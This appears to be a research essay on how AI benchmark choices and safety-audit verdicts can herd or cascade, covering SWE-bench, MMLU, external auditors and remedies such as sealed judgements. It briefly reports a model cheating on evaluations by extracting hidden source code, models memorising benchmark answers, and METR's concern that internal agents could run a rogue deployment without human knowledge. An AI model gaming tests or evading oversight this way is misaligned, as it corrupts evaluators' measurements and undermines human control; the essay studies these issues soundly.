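OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to repair a faulty test. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a report of a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. Tests hidden from the model then grade the change. Some of these tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented the result in August 2024. OpenAI was already using coding ability to judge how far a model could act on its own, so the test also mattered for safety.

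An information cascade was unlikely to start this way, because the first outside users had much more evidence than OpenAI's choice of the test. They could read about an expert review of every task. The test soon became a standard part of release announcements.

The faults in SWE-bench Verified were also known. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors. But OpenAI, the test's most influential user, kept using it until progress slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

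#### OpenAI's reasons for leaving

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mentioned. In another, the instructions described one bug but the tests checked for fixes to three.

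The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

The other problem was that models had been trained on some of the answers. For each task, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

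Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, which makes a high score hard to interpret. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own reports, Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5%. That leaves about 22 tasks unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the solutions.

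#### Who followed

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, until something better appeared. Some developers kept reporting both tests.

| Model, 2026 | Developer | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, April | Anthropic | 87.6% | Reported |
| GPT-5.5, April | OpenAI | Not reported | 58.6% |
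| Claude Mythos 5, June | Anthropic | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| SWE-1.7, July | Cognition | Not in main results | Not in main results |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| SWE-2.1, November | Cognition | Not in main results | Not in main results |

Alibaba also published a Verified score for Qwen 3.7 Max in May, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, There's AI For That's list of developers' results.

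Anthropic was already reporting SWE-Bench Pro in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before OpenAI moved to that test. Anthropic also kept Verified. The table of contents in its system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, five months after OpenAI's announcement, still listed both tests.

Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it added a footnote saying its checks had flagged possible memorisation in some SWE-bench problems. OpenAI put a similar warning beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra complains that the laboratories know enough to add these footnotes but keep publishing the scores as headline numbers.

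A developer may read about a flaw, find signs of it in its own checks and still report the score. A wish for comparable scores can explain this better than a pure cascade, which can't account for it, since Anthropic's customers may want to compare a new model with older ones. Anthropic may also report the score without relying on the test. It promoted Opus 5's coding in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* with results from the newer tests Frontier-Bench and CursorBench. Similarly, Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but keeps the test's results online.

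Cognition, which makes coding tools, dropped the SWE-Bench tests more completely. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported results on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a related test covering more programming languages, but not on Verified or Pro. By November, the main results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) included none of the three. Cognition may have followed OpenAI, but it also had its own benchmark, FrontierCode, to promote. Scores also varied far more between models on the tests it chose, ranging from 7.9 to 73.1 on one of them.

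#### From one flawed test to another

Anyone who took OpenAI's advice in February had to reconsider within five months. OpenAI had checked SWE-Bench Pro for leaked answers and found fewer than in Verified, but it didn't publish a comparable audit of the tasks until July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated those tasks and found 200 broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI put the true share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation, this time without naming a replacement. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July.

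So the recommended test may have contained more faulty tasks than the one it replaced, although the 16% for Verified is only a minimum. An evaluator that followed OpenAI was relying on the company's reputation for an aspect of quality that the company hadn't fully checked. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how staff at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 and fixed several problems in the software when the Center adopted the test for a public dashboard. But reproducing a score shows that two evaluators ran a test in the same way, not that its tasks are sound, because a badly designed task will fail the same correct answer both times.

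Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, stopped using SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, it switched to a test called DeepSWE because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's saved history. Since the firm acted earlier than OpenAI and for a different reason, it looks like it made its own judgement rather than responding to OpenAI.

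Developers' own scores may have influenced their choices. When OpenAI left SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best published score. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was more than 20 points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from leaving both tests, and Anthropic from keeping them. The choice of test can change how developers rank. When Artificial Analysis switched tests, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points in the Artificial Analysis coding index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

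But self-interest doesn't make OpenAI's findings wrong. Wang and colleagues' auditing tool flagged OpenAI's two examples from Verified without access to OpenAI's post. OpenAI didn't publish task-by-task findings for either test, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't check the whole audit this way or remove only the faulty tasks. They can either accept OpenAI's verdict on a test or repeat most of the work.

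OpenAI did the check itself, so its departure from SWE-bench Verified alone doesn't show that a cascade broke. The developers that followed might have been in a cascade that one disclosure ended, or they might have been following OpenAI's lead both in adopting tests and in dropping them. Following OpenAI's lead would better explain any developer that moved to SWE-Bench Pro in February and dropped it in July without doing its own check in between. But OpenAI's reasons were public both times, so some developers may have read them and agreed.

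### MMLU

MMLU is a test of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, and some of its official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. It released the sample, with each error labelled, as MMLU-Redux. Correcting the rest of the test automatically proved difficult.

Researchers were still using MMLU when Hardy and colleagues held their interviews three months later, although some people in the field knew about its errors. This is consistent with a coordination benefit from using the same test as others.

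By the summer of 2026, the leading developers had dropped the original test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no MMLU scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max or three smaller models from outside India.

Versions of MMLU survive under similar names, so a claim that developers "still report MMLU" may be true only of those versions. The table of contents in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists GMMLU, a multilingual version, but not plain MMLU. Agarwal and Jain also list a score of 91.6 for Opus 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. Switching to another version doesn't necessarily remove the errors. If a question has the wrong official answer in English, its translation will too unless somebody corrects it.

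#### Errors or saturation

Leading developers probably stopped using the tests mainly because of saturation. Agarwal and Jain think so, but they infer this from missing scores and acknowledge that a developer might have run a test without publishing the result.

Developers' choice of replacement supports the view that they dropped the test mainly because it could no longer distinguish between models, rather than because of its errors. If the errors had been the main problem, a corrected set of the same questions would have solved it. Instead, Anthropic's card includes Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test on which Opus 5 scored 64.7 with tools. Developers had also known about the errors for a long time, yet people kept using the test while it could still distinguish between models.

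The two causes aren't completely separate. If 6.5% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 93.5%. It could do better only by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the test. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6, only about three points below that limit. Errors therefore make a test saturate sooner, and they can decide which model comes first once all the leading models are near the top. (The limit is approximate, because some of the errors are unclear questions rather than wrong answers.)

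Errors do seem to have mattered to some developers, such as InfiX AI, which replaced MMLU with a cleaner version.

A general move away from MMLU is weak evidence of a cascade, even if it happened quickly. Every developer can see from published scores that a test is saturated, so they may all leave at about the same time without learning anything from one another. If they also wanted comparable scores, each departure would give the others less reason to stay. Reputational herding would produce much the same pattern, because a developer takes little risk by joining its rivals on a harder test.

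Two Indian companies, Sarvam AI and Krutrim, still published MMLU scores for the models that Agarwal and Jain studied. They had little reason to do so for comparison with current rivals, since none of the seven models from outside India had a score to compare. They may have wanted to show progress over older models or to advertise a result that looks good.

But Sarvam also publishes unflattering results. It reported 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 46.0 for Inkling, a much larger model from outside India. MMLU may remain useful to a developer whose models are still improving on it.

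## When an auditor copies a verdict on a model

An auditor who repeats someone else's verdict on a model, such as "this model is below the danger threshold", adds no new evidence. Deferring can still be sensible, and one favourable verdict may be enough to make every later auditor defer. Studies of organ transplants and credit ratings have found signs that experts follow earlier verdicts. No verdict cascade among AI auditors appears to have been documented, though some of their verdicts rely on earlier ones.

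### Why a single pass can be enough

Suppose auditors examine a new model one after another, and each must pass it as safe or fail it as dangerous. Four in five such models are safe. Each auditor's tests are right 70% of the time, and each auditor sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. Passing a dangerous model is three times as bad as failing a safe one, so an auditor passes a model only if the odds that it is safe are better than 3 to 1.

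The first auditor follows its own tests. A good result raises the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to about 9 to 1, and a bad one lowers them to 1.7 to 1. If the first auditor passes the model and the second gets a bad result, the two results cancel and the odds return to 4 to 1, which is enough for a pass. The second auditor therefore passes the model whatever its own tests show, and so does every auditor after it. In the long run, auditors who work this way end up passing 38% of dangerous models. Five auditors who pooled their results would pass only 16%.

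More cautious auditors would herd toward failing a model instead of passing it. If passing a dangerous model were five times as bad as failing a safe one, a single failure would start a cascade of failures, while a cascade of passes would need two passes in a row to start.

### When the developer speaks first

The first verdict on a model usually comes from its developer, which wants to release it. Suppose half of all developers would call their model safe whatever they found, and the rest would report honestly. If a developer's tests are no better than an auditor's, a verdict of "safe" multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.31. An auditor whose own test gives a bad result then puts the odds at 2.2 to 1 and fails the model.

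Developers usually know much more about their models than outsiders do. If a developer's tests are right 95% of the time, its verdict that a model is safe multiplies the odds of safety by 1.86, even after the auditor allows for the developer's bias. An auditor whose own test gives a bad result then still puts the odds at 3.2 to 1 in favor of safety and passes the model. Every auditor therefore defers to the developer, and 52.5% of dangerous models get through.

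A small improvement in the auditor's own tests would change this. If the tests were right 72% of the time instead of 70%, a bad result would bring the odds below 3 to 1 and the auditor would fail the model. More time and better access could therefore decide whether an outside audit adds anything to the developer's verdict.

An auditor can also read the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the verdict. That is hard if the developer hasn't said what evidence would have changed its mind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a set of reporting criteria. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have disproved its conclusion about a model's chemical or biological abilities. Anthropic's September 2026 card did better, since it stated in advance which scores on its biology tests would be notable.

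### Kidneys that other patients refused

Patients waiting for a kidney face a similar problem. In the United States, a kidney from a deceased donor is offered to compatible patients one by one, in queue order, until somebody accepts it. A patient who gets an offer knows that everyone ahead in the queue refused the kidney, but not why. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied 9,384 decisions to accept or refuse a kidney, made by 338 patients in Texas and covering 275 kidneys of one blood type. Patients accepted only 2.9% of offers.

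Zhang's simplest evidence comes from 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from one donor. On average, the kidney accepted sooner went to the 30th patient in the queue, and the other went to the 45th. Because Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted sooner, some gap was inevitable, so the gap doesn't by itself show the effect of early refusals. If every patient had an independent 2.9% chance of accepting each kidney, the average gap would be about 34 places.

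The stronger evidence comes from a statistical model that accounted for tissue match, the kidney's time in cold storage and each patient's chances of a better offer later. Patients' decisions best fitted the explanation that they took earlier refusals as a sign that the kidney was poor. Four other explanations fitted less well, including one in which all the patients knew something bad about the kidney that the researcher couldn't see.

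Zhang then simulated what would happen if patients knew less or more. The table gives the results as shares of all decisions.

| What simulated patients used | Correct decisions | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own information only | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| Their own information and earlier refusals | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Everyone's information so far | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

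Watching others led patients to accept far fewer bad kidneys but refuse far more good ones, so it hardly changed how often they were right. Sharing the reasons for refusals removed most of both kinds of mistake.

De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2019), in *Herding in Quality Assessment*, doubted that Zhang's controls were enough, because poor organs move further down a queue even without copying. They used British records of every deceased-donor liver and kidney offered between 2006 and 2015, and compared transplant centres that held the same place in the queue. Their test relies on differences in how well centres judge organs. When a skilled centre refuses an organ on its own judgement, the organ is probably bad, so the next centre should be more likely to refuse it too. If centres in second place often copy the first, their skill should affect the third centre's decision less than the first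 centre's skill does. The records matched this prediction.

Centres ignored their own assessment in an estimated 66% of liver decisions and 54% of kidney decisions. The estimates come from a model of the centres' reasoning, because nobody recorded what each centre privately thought. The harm was modest, with centres discarding about 10% more organs than they would have if they had seen everyone's assessments. If they had all ignored one another, they would have discarded 35% fewer organs than if they had seen every assessment, but only by accepting many bad ones.

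The kidney transplant queue is a good comparison because each decision-maker sees earlier verdicts without the reasons, and nobody gains from matching the others. But once a kidney is accepted, it isn't offered to anyone else, so only refusals can accumulate, whereas the worry with AI audits is that passes will. Patients and doctors also have to decide quickly, because a kidney is normally unusable after 48 hours, while an auditor may have weeks and can read any reasons other auditors have published.

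An auditor asked to test a model before release learns something from the request itself, just as a patient far down the queue learns something from receiving an offer. The patient can infer that everyone ahead said no, and the auditor can infer that the developer hasn't found a reason to shelve the model.

### Downgrades of mortgage securities

Credit-rating agencies are closer to AI auditors, since they issue verdicts on complicated products whose makers choose and pay them. Lugo, Croce and Faff (2015), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, examined 9,242 slices of American subprime mortgage securities that Moody's, S&P or Fitch had downgraded, or warned they might downgrade, between June 2007 and July 2011. The researchers estimated how much one agency's downgrade raised the rate at which another agency downgraded the same slice, after allowing for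 loan quality and the security's structure.

| After a downgrade by | Moody's rate rose by | S&P's rate rose by | Fitch's rate rose by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | – | 145% | 59% |
| S&P | 141% | – | 65% |
| Fitch | 21% | 68% | – |

Fitch usually downgraded before its rivals did, ahead of Moody's on 55% of the slices they both rated and ahead of S&P on 64%. Yet Moody's responded much less to Fitch's downgrades than to S&P's. Lugo and colleagues attribute this to Fitch's weaker reputation, since it had a smaller market share and a slightly less accurate record. Moody's could have been herding to protect its own reputation, or it could have been learning honestly, since a downgrade from a better-informed rival deserves more weight.

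The pattern could also arise with less copying than the figures suggest. Mortgage borrowers were defaulting in large numbers, and two agencies that read the same bad news would tend to downgrade the same securities within a short time of each other. The researchers controlled for the monthly change in each slice's protection against losses, but they couldn't control for everything the agencies knew.

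Agreement before the crisis had been little protection. In June 2007, about 97% of the slices rated by both Moody's and S&P counted as investment grade, and the two agencies gave exactly the same rating to three-quarters of them. Every one of these slices later suffered a downgrade or a warning. (The researchers chose slices for that reason, so the figures don't show how often agreed ratings were wrong in general.)

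Issuers could also influence which ratings the public saw by paying a fee to reject a provisional rating and trying another agency. AI developers could do something similar if they chose their auditors and could stop an audit quietly.

The comparison with rating agencies is weaker when it comes to correcting mistakes. Agencies revise their verdicts for years as borrowers repay or default, whereas AI auditors get little feedback about rare disasters.

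### What AI auditors see and what they may publish

Outside auditors seem to have few chances to copy one another before they report. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), for example, only the METR researchers working on an unreleased model have access to information about it, and they refer to it by a codename. But the developer may see results from all its auditors.

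The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded the terms that eight developers gave outside testers as of November 2025. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Who could publish the results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Testers, after company review |
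| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Google DeepMind's staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Testers, after company review |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Testers, freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside tests mentioned | – |

OpenAI let testers publish without approval if they tested the released model, but it had the final say over what its system card included about their work. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers and didn't name them. Its own staff used the testers' raw data to rate the severity of the harms and write the internal reports, so anyone who relied on Google DeepMind's account was relying on the developer's reading of outside evidence. At Anthropic, testers shared early findings so the company could try to reproduce them and compare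 them with its own. This helps catch mistakes, but the developer's view could also influence the auditor's before either publishes.

Good access doesn't ensure that an auditor can publish everything. In spring 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR clearly didn't copy this verdict from the developers, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that it offered companies a "silent exit option", and that its need for good relations with them affected some judgement calls, including which redactions it resisted. If companies that expected a bad verdict could leave without the public knowing, readers would see too many good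 verdicts, much as they see too few rejected benchmarks in system cards.

There are also few outside auditors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them. The same outside groups appeared in several developers' cards, and some got money from developers whose models they helped test. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

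### Verdicts that rest on earlier verdicts

When a new model is only slightly better than the last one, an auditor can save effort by starting from the last verdict. METR did so in November 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had found that models modestly better than GPT-5 were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control, so it asked whether the new model was a modest improvement.

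METR still ran new tests. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR also projected that OpenAI's models might reach about 13 hours by April 2026 in the worst case, and it considered even 20 hours too low for these dangers. A far higher result would have undermined this reasoning, so METR's conclusion depended on its own evidence and METR wasn't in a cascade.

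The verdict also depended on assurances from OpenAI, which METR assumed were true and didn't verify. OpenAI said, among other things, that it hadn't trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. If OpenAI then cited METR's verdict in support of its own, a reader who treated the two verdicts as independent would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

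METR had to rely more heavily on the developer in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) considered none of these figures reliable, but still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of existing ones.

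Of these cases, this one comes closest to copying a verdict. METR's main test could hardly settle the question, so it made sense to give OpenAI's scores more weight, and METR told readers it had done so. But METR used OpenAI's evidence rather than its conclusion, and added its own findings about the model's cheating. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed any of METR's conclusions.

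Developers also carry their own verdicts from one model to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that tests of Opus 5 had found no new concerning alignment properties. The argument is reasonable, but any mistake in the judgement of Fable 5 could carry over to the judgement of Opus 5. Small mistakes can also add up over a series of models. If each comparison with the previous model had a 5% chance of missing an increase in danger, the chance of missing at least one over five comparisons would be about 23%.

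The EU's code of practice for AI developers also sometimes allows an old verdict to take the place of a new outside test. The code asks signatories to get independent outside evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it exempts a model "already proven comparably safe", as well as developers who can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

Even when auditors do new work, they often begin with a developer's claim. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm evaluations or claims" about critical abilities and safeguards. METR has reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of sabotage and of automated research. A reviewer who looks only at the developer's argument can find gaps in it, but may miss a danger that the developer never tested for. New testing can find more. In March 2026, METR reported that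 one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### Bad findings and missing disagreements

Outside evaluators publish many adverse results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It classed 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. If auditors mostly repeated developers' reassurances, they would presumably publish fewer of these.

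For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, there was no documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Such a response could be a change to the model or a new safeguard that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings, because a company may fix a problem quietly or announce a safeguard without crediting the people who prompted it. But the next auditor can't tell whether the company fixed the problem, disputed it or did nothing. If the company then declares a new version safe, an auditor who accepts that verdict may be accepting the company's answer to a criticism when nobody has checked that answer.

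There appears to be no public case of two outside auditors reaching opposite verdicts on the same danger in the same model. Auditors often study different dangers, so the lack of disagreement may not mean that they copy one another. Of the nine outside groups that the Future of Life Institute lists for GPT-5, SecureBio worked on biological risks, Pattern Labs on hacking, Apollo Research on deception, and METR on automated research and rogue replication. But the American and British government institutes both covered hacking, biology and chemistry, so they could have disagreed with each other or with the specialists.

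Confidentiality would make a verdict cascade hard to detect, because published reports rarely record what an auditor thought before learning of other verdicts. Auditors could create such a record by sealing their findings before comparing them.

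## Ways to keep evaluators' judgements independent

Evaluators could protect their independence in several ways, but each addresses only some of the reasons they converge on the same test. For example, hiding earlier choices can prevent a cascade, but it does not stop evaluators from knowingly keeping a poor test because everyone else uses it.

### Recording a judgement first

Breast-screening clinics do something similar to sealing an auditor's findings. In England, two people read each woman's mammograms, and the first reader's decision is sometimes hidden from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared readings where the second reader knew the first decision with readings where they didn't, for 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to recall her too if they knew. The odds of recall were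 about 8% lower when the first decision was hidden, with no clear change in how many cancers the readers found. This was a cohort study, so something other than the hiding may explain part of the difference.

When the readers disagreed, the case went to arbitration, so a second reader who copied the first reader's decision to recall a woman also removed her chance of a further opinion. Disagreement between two AI auditors would likewise give everyone a reason to examine the model more closely.

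Sealing each auditor's first judgement helps prevent cascades because later auditors can see what each one found independently, as well as what it decided after reading the others' judgements. It should also weaken reputational herding. An auditor that doesn't know the other verdicts can't match them on purpose, and its own evidence is usually its best guide to what competent colleagues will say. Sealing doesn't prevent this herding if a model or test is already well known for being good, because the auditor can then guess the popular answer.

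Sealing auditors' scores adds little expense if they were going to run their own tests anyway, and they can still compare scores afterwards to catch a faulty set-up, as the International Network advises. Adding a second opinion where none was planned costs more and brings false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms. Second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers had passed. Screening found cancer in 82 of them, and the other 530 were false alarms.

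### Publishing reasons and rejected tests

Evaluators can help prevent cascades by publishing their reasons, because a cascade depends on the evidence behind earlier judgements staying hidden. In the kidney study, sharing the reasons for refusals removed most of the simulated patients' mistakes.

Rejected tests deserve at least as much attention as adopted ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people see how many others have adopted something, but not how many rejected it or how many chose before them. A cascade of rejections can't start in this model because nobody can see the rejections. In a large population, a cascade of adoptions is almost certain, whether or not the thing is good. Readers of system cards that list only the tests a laboratory ran are in a similar position.

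Publishing a single check of a test too early can make evaluators' choices worse. Suppose each evaluator's own check of the barking-dog benchmark is right 70% of the time, and somebody publishes one that is right 75% of the time before anyone has chosen. Everyone should follow the published check, so they are all wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15.5% if nobody had published anything. Publishing two independent checks of that quality would cut the error to about 12%, because evaluators would rely on their own evidence whenever the two disagreed. A body that plans to publish checks of a new test should therefore probably wait until it has more than one.

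Disclosure also takes staff time, can reveal test items to developers who might train on them, and makes it easier for laboratories to criticise tests on which they score badly. A laboratory faces these drawbacks itself, while others get most of the benefit.

### Letting some evaluators decide without looking

Suppose the first five evaluators choose between the barking-dog benchmark and the older test without seeing one another's choices. With *p* at 0.7, the chance that most of them are right is

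$$0.7^5+5(0.7^4)(0.3)+10(0.7^3)(0.3^2)\approx0.837$$

A majority vote of five independent evaluators is slightly less reliable than an ordinary cascade, which is right 84.5% of the time in the long run. Two opinions can be enough to start a cascade, but it begins only when one side is two choices ahead. Five independent evaluators split three to two 44% of the time, so the majority often leads by only one.

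A sixth evaluator that sees all five choices follows its own signal if they split three to two. That signal either adds to the majority or creates a tie, and the rule for ties is to follow one's own signal. In that case, the sixth evaluator is right 70% of the time, as often as the majority. If the split is more uneven, it follows the majority. Overall, it is right 83.7% of the time, the same as the majority of the five and less than two percentage points more often than a sixth evaluator in the ordinary order.

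The benefit is larger for those who come later.

| Evaluator | Right in the ordinary order | Right if the first five don't look |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Third and fourth | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| Fifth | 81.9% | 70.0% |
| Sixth | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| Seventh and eighth | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Much later | 84.5% | 90.1% |

Later evaluators do better because a lopsided result among the first five is strong evidence. The odds that the majority is right are almost 13 to 1 after a four-to-one split and 69 to 1 after a unanimous result, while the odds that an ordinary cascade is right stay at 5.4 to 1 however long it lasts. The majority becomes reliable with more independent evaluators, and is right about 92% of the time with 11 and 97% with 21.

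Under this scheme, the third, fourth and fifth evaluators together make about 0.29 fewer correct choices than they would have made by watching the others. The gains to later evaluators don't make up for that loss until the twelfth has chosen, so the scheme would do more harm than good in a field with only ten evaluators.

*Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2002) calls the people who must choose early "guinea pigs" and works out how many a group should have. An earlier version, in Sgroi's *Theories of Learning in Economics* (2000), puts the best number at 22 out of 100 people when signals are right two-thirds of the time and undecided people toss a coin. The group then gains about twice as much as it would if everyone chose one after another. With 50 people the best number is 14, which is a larger share. If signals are right 80% of the time, 12 out of 100 are enough.

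Sgroi also considers a seller who wants as many people as possible to buy. With the same 100 people, a seller with a good product would want 28 to choose early. A seller with a bad product would want only 20, because a bigger group would be more likely to reveal that the product is bad. This is a reason not to let a benchmark's builder decide how many outsiders examine it before release.

In Sgroi's model, the second person gains nothing from seeing the first one's choice, so the two can choose separately, as can the third and fourth. If undecided evaluators toss a coin, their choices can hide what they found. Choosing separately in pairs prevents this and, at *p* = 0.7, cuts the chance of a wrong cascade from 24.7% to 15.5%.

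Separate groups could serve the same purpose if they compared their findings at the right time. *Interacting Information Cascades* studies two groups linked by one person who belongs to both. If that person chooses too early, learning stops too soon, and if they choose too late, few people are left to benefit. The best time is later when signals are poor, as signals about the validity of safety tests probably are. For example, American and European auditors might examine a new test separately for some months before discussing it.

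These measures would be hard to arrange for a benchmark that everyone already knows. Hiding evaluators' choices from one another also won't help if they have all read the same misleading paper.

### Paying for checks

An evaluator who checks a test pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose each of 21 evaluators in a cascade values the right choice at $1,000, and a $480 automated audit of both tests would raise their accuracy from 84.5% to 95%. The audit is worth about $105 to each evaluator, so none would buy it alone. Together they would gain about $2,200, and a common fund could pay for the audit with about $23 from each.

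Subsidizing only part of the cost of a check can have no effect. In the earlier example with costly signals, the second evaluator gained nothing from one quick check, so it would copy the first unless somebody refunded the whole cost. A funder would do better to pay for a thorough check and require its publication, whatever the result. Checking validity would be the expensive part, because somebody has to compare models' scores with how those models behave elsewhere.

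In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) worked out how people should choose if they cared about everyone who chooses after them. Under certain conditions on the signals people receive, they should lean against whatever is popular, because others learn more from choices that do. Some herding remains even then, because at some point the information from another experiment no longer justifies running it. The best payment scheme rewards people when the next person makes the same choice. For test audits, that might mean paying more for a check that the next evaluator relies on, though a crude version would reward auditors for endorsing tests that were already popular.

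Funding can also go to badly designed assessments. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of a test could be too narrow in the same way if auditors looked for mislabelled items but didn't examine what the score means.

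### Switching together, and expiry dates

The measures so far would do little to move evaluators who keep using a poor test so that their scores stay comparable, because they already know the test is poor. In the earlier example, each evaluator got 1.1 from keeping the barking-dog benchmark, 1 from switching alone, and 1.5 from switching together.

Agreeing on a date to switch would address this, even without everyone's consent. If six of the 21 evaluators switched together, each would get 1.125, so they would gain immediately even if nobody followed. The others would then have good reason to follow, since the newer test would also be worth more to them.

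But a joint switch is dangerous if the new test has a good reputation because evaluators copied one another. If they settled on it in an ordinary cascade, there is a 15.5% chance that they are leaving the better test for the worse one. Before the switch, one good check might have broken the cascade. Afterwards, an evaluator that discovers the mistake gets a payoff of 1 for going back alone and 1.1 for staying, so the mistake becomes stable. OpenAI's short-lived recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro shows how easily a replacement can attract users before anyone has checked it properly. Evaluators should therefore check the new test independently before they set a date for the switch.

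Expiry dates would make evaluators reconsider a test at regular intervals. A model by Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith, which Sgroi sets out, gives some support for this. In the model, the better option can change over time, so old choices gradually lose their value as evidence and every cascade ends. If *p* is 0.7 and there is a 5% chance that the better test changes after each choice, at most five evaluators in a row can be in a cascade, or 26 if the chance is 1%.

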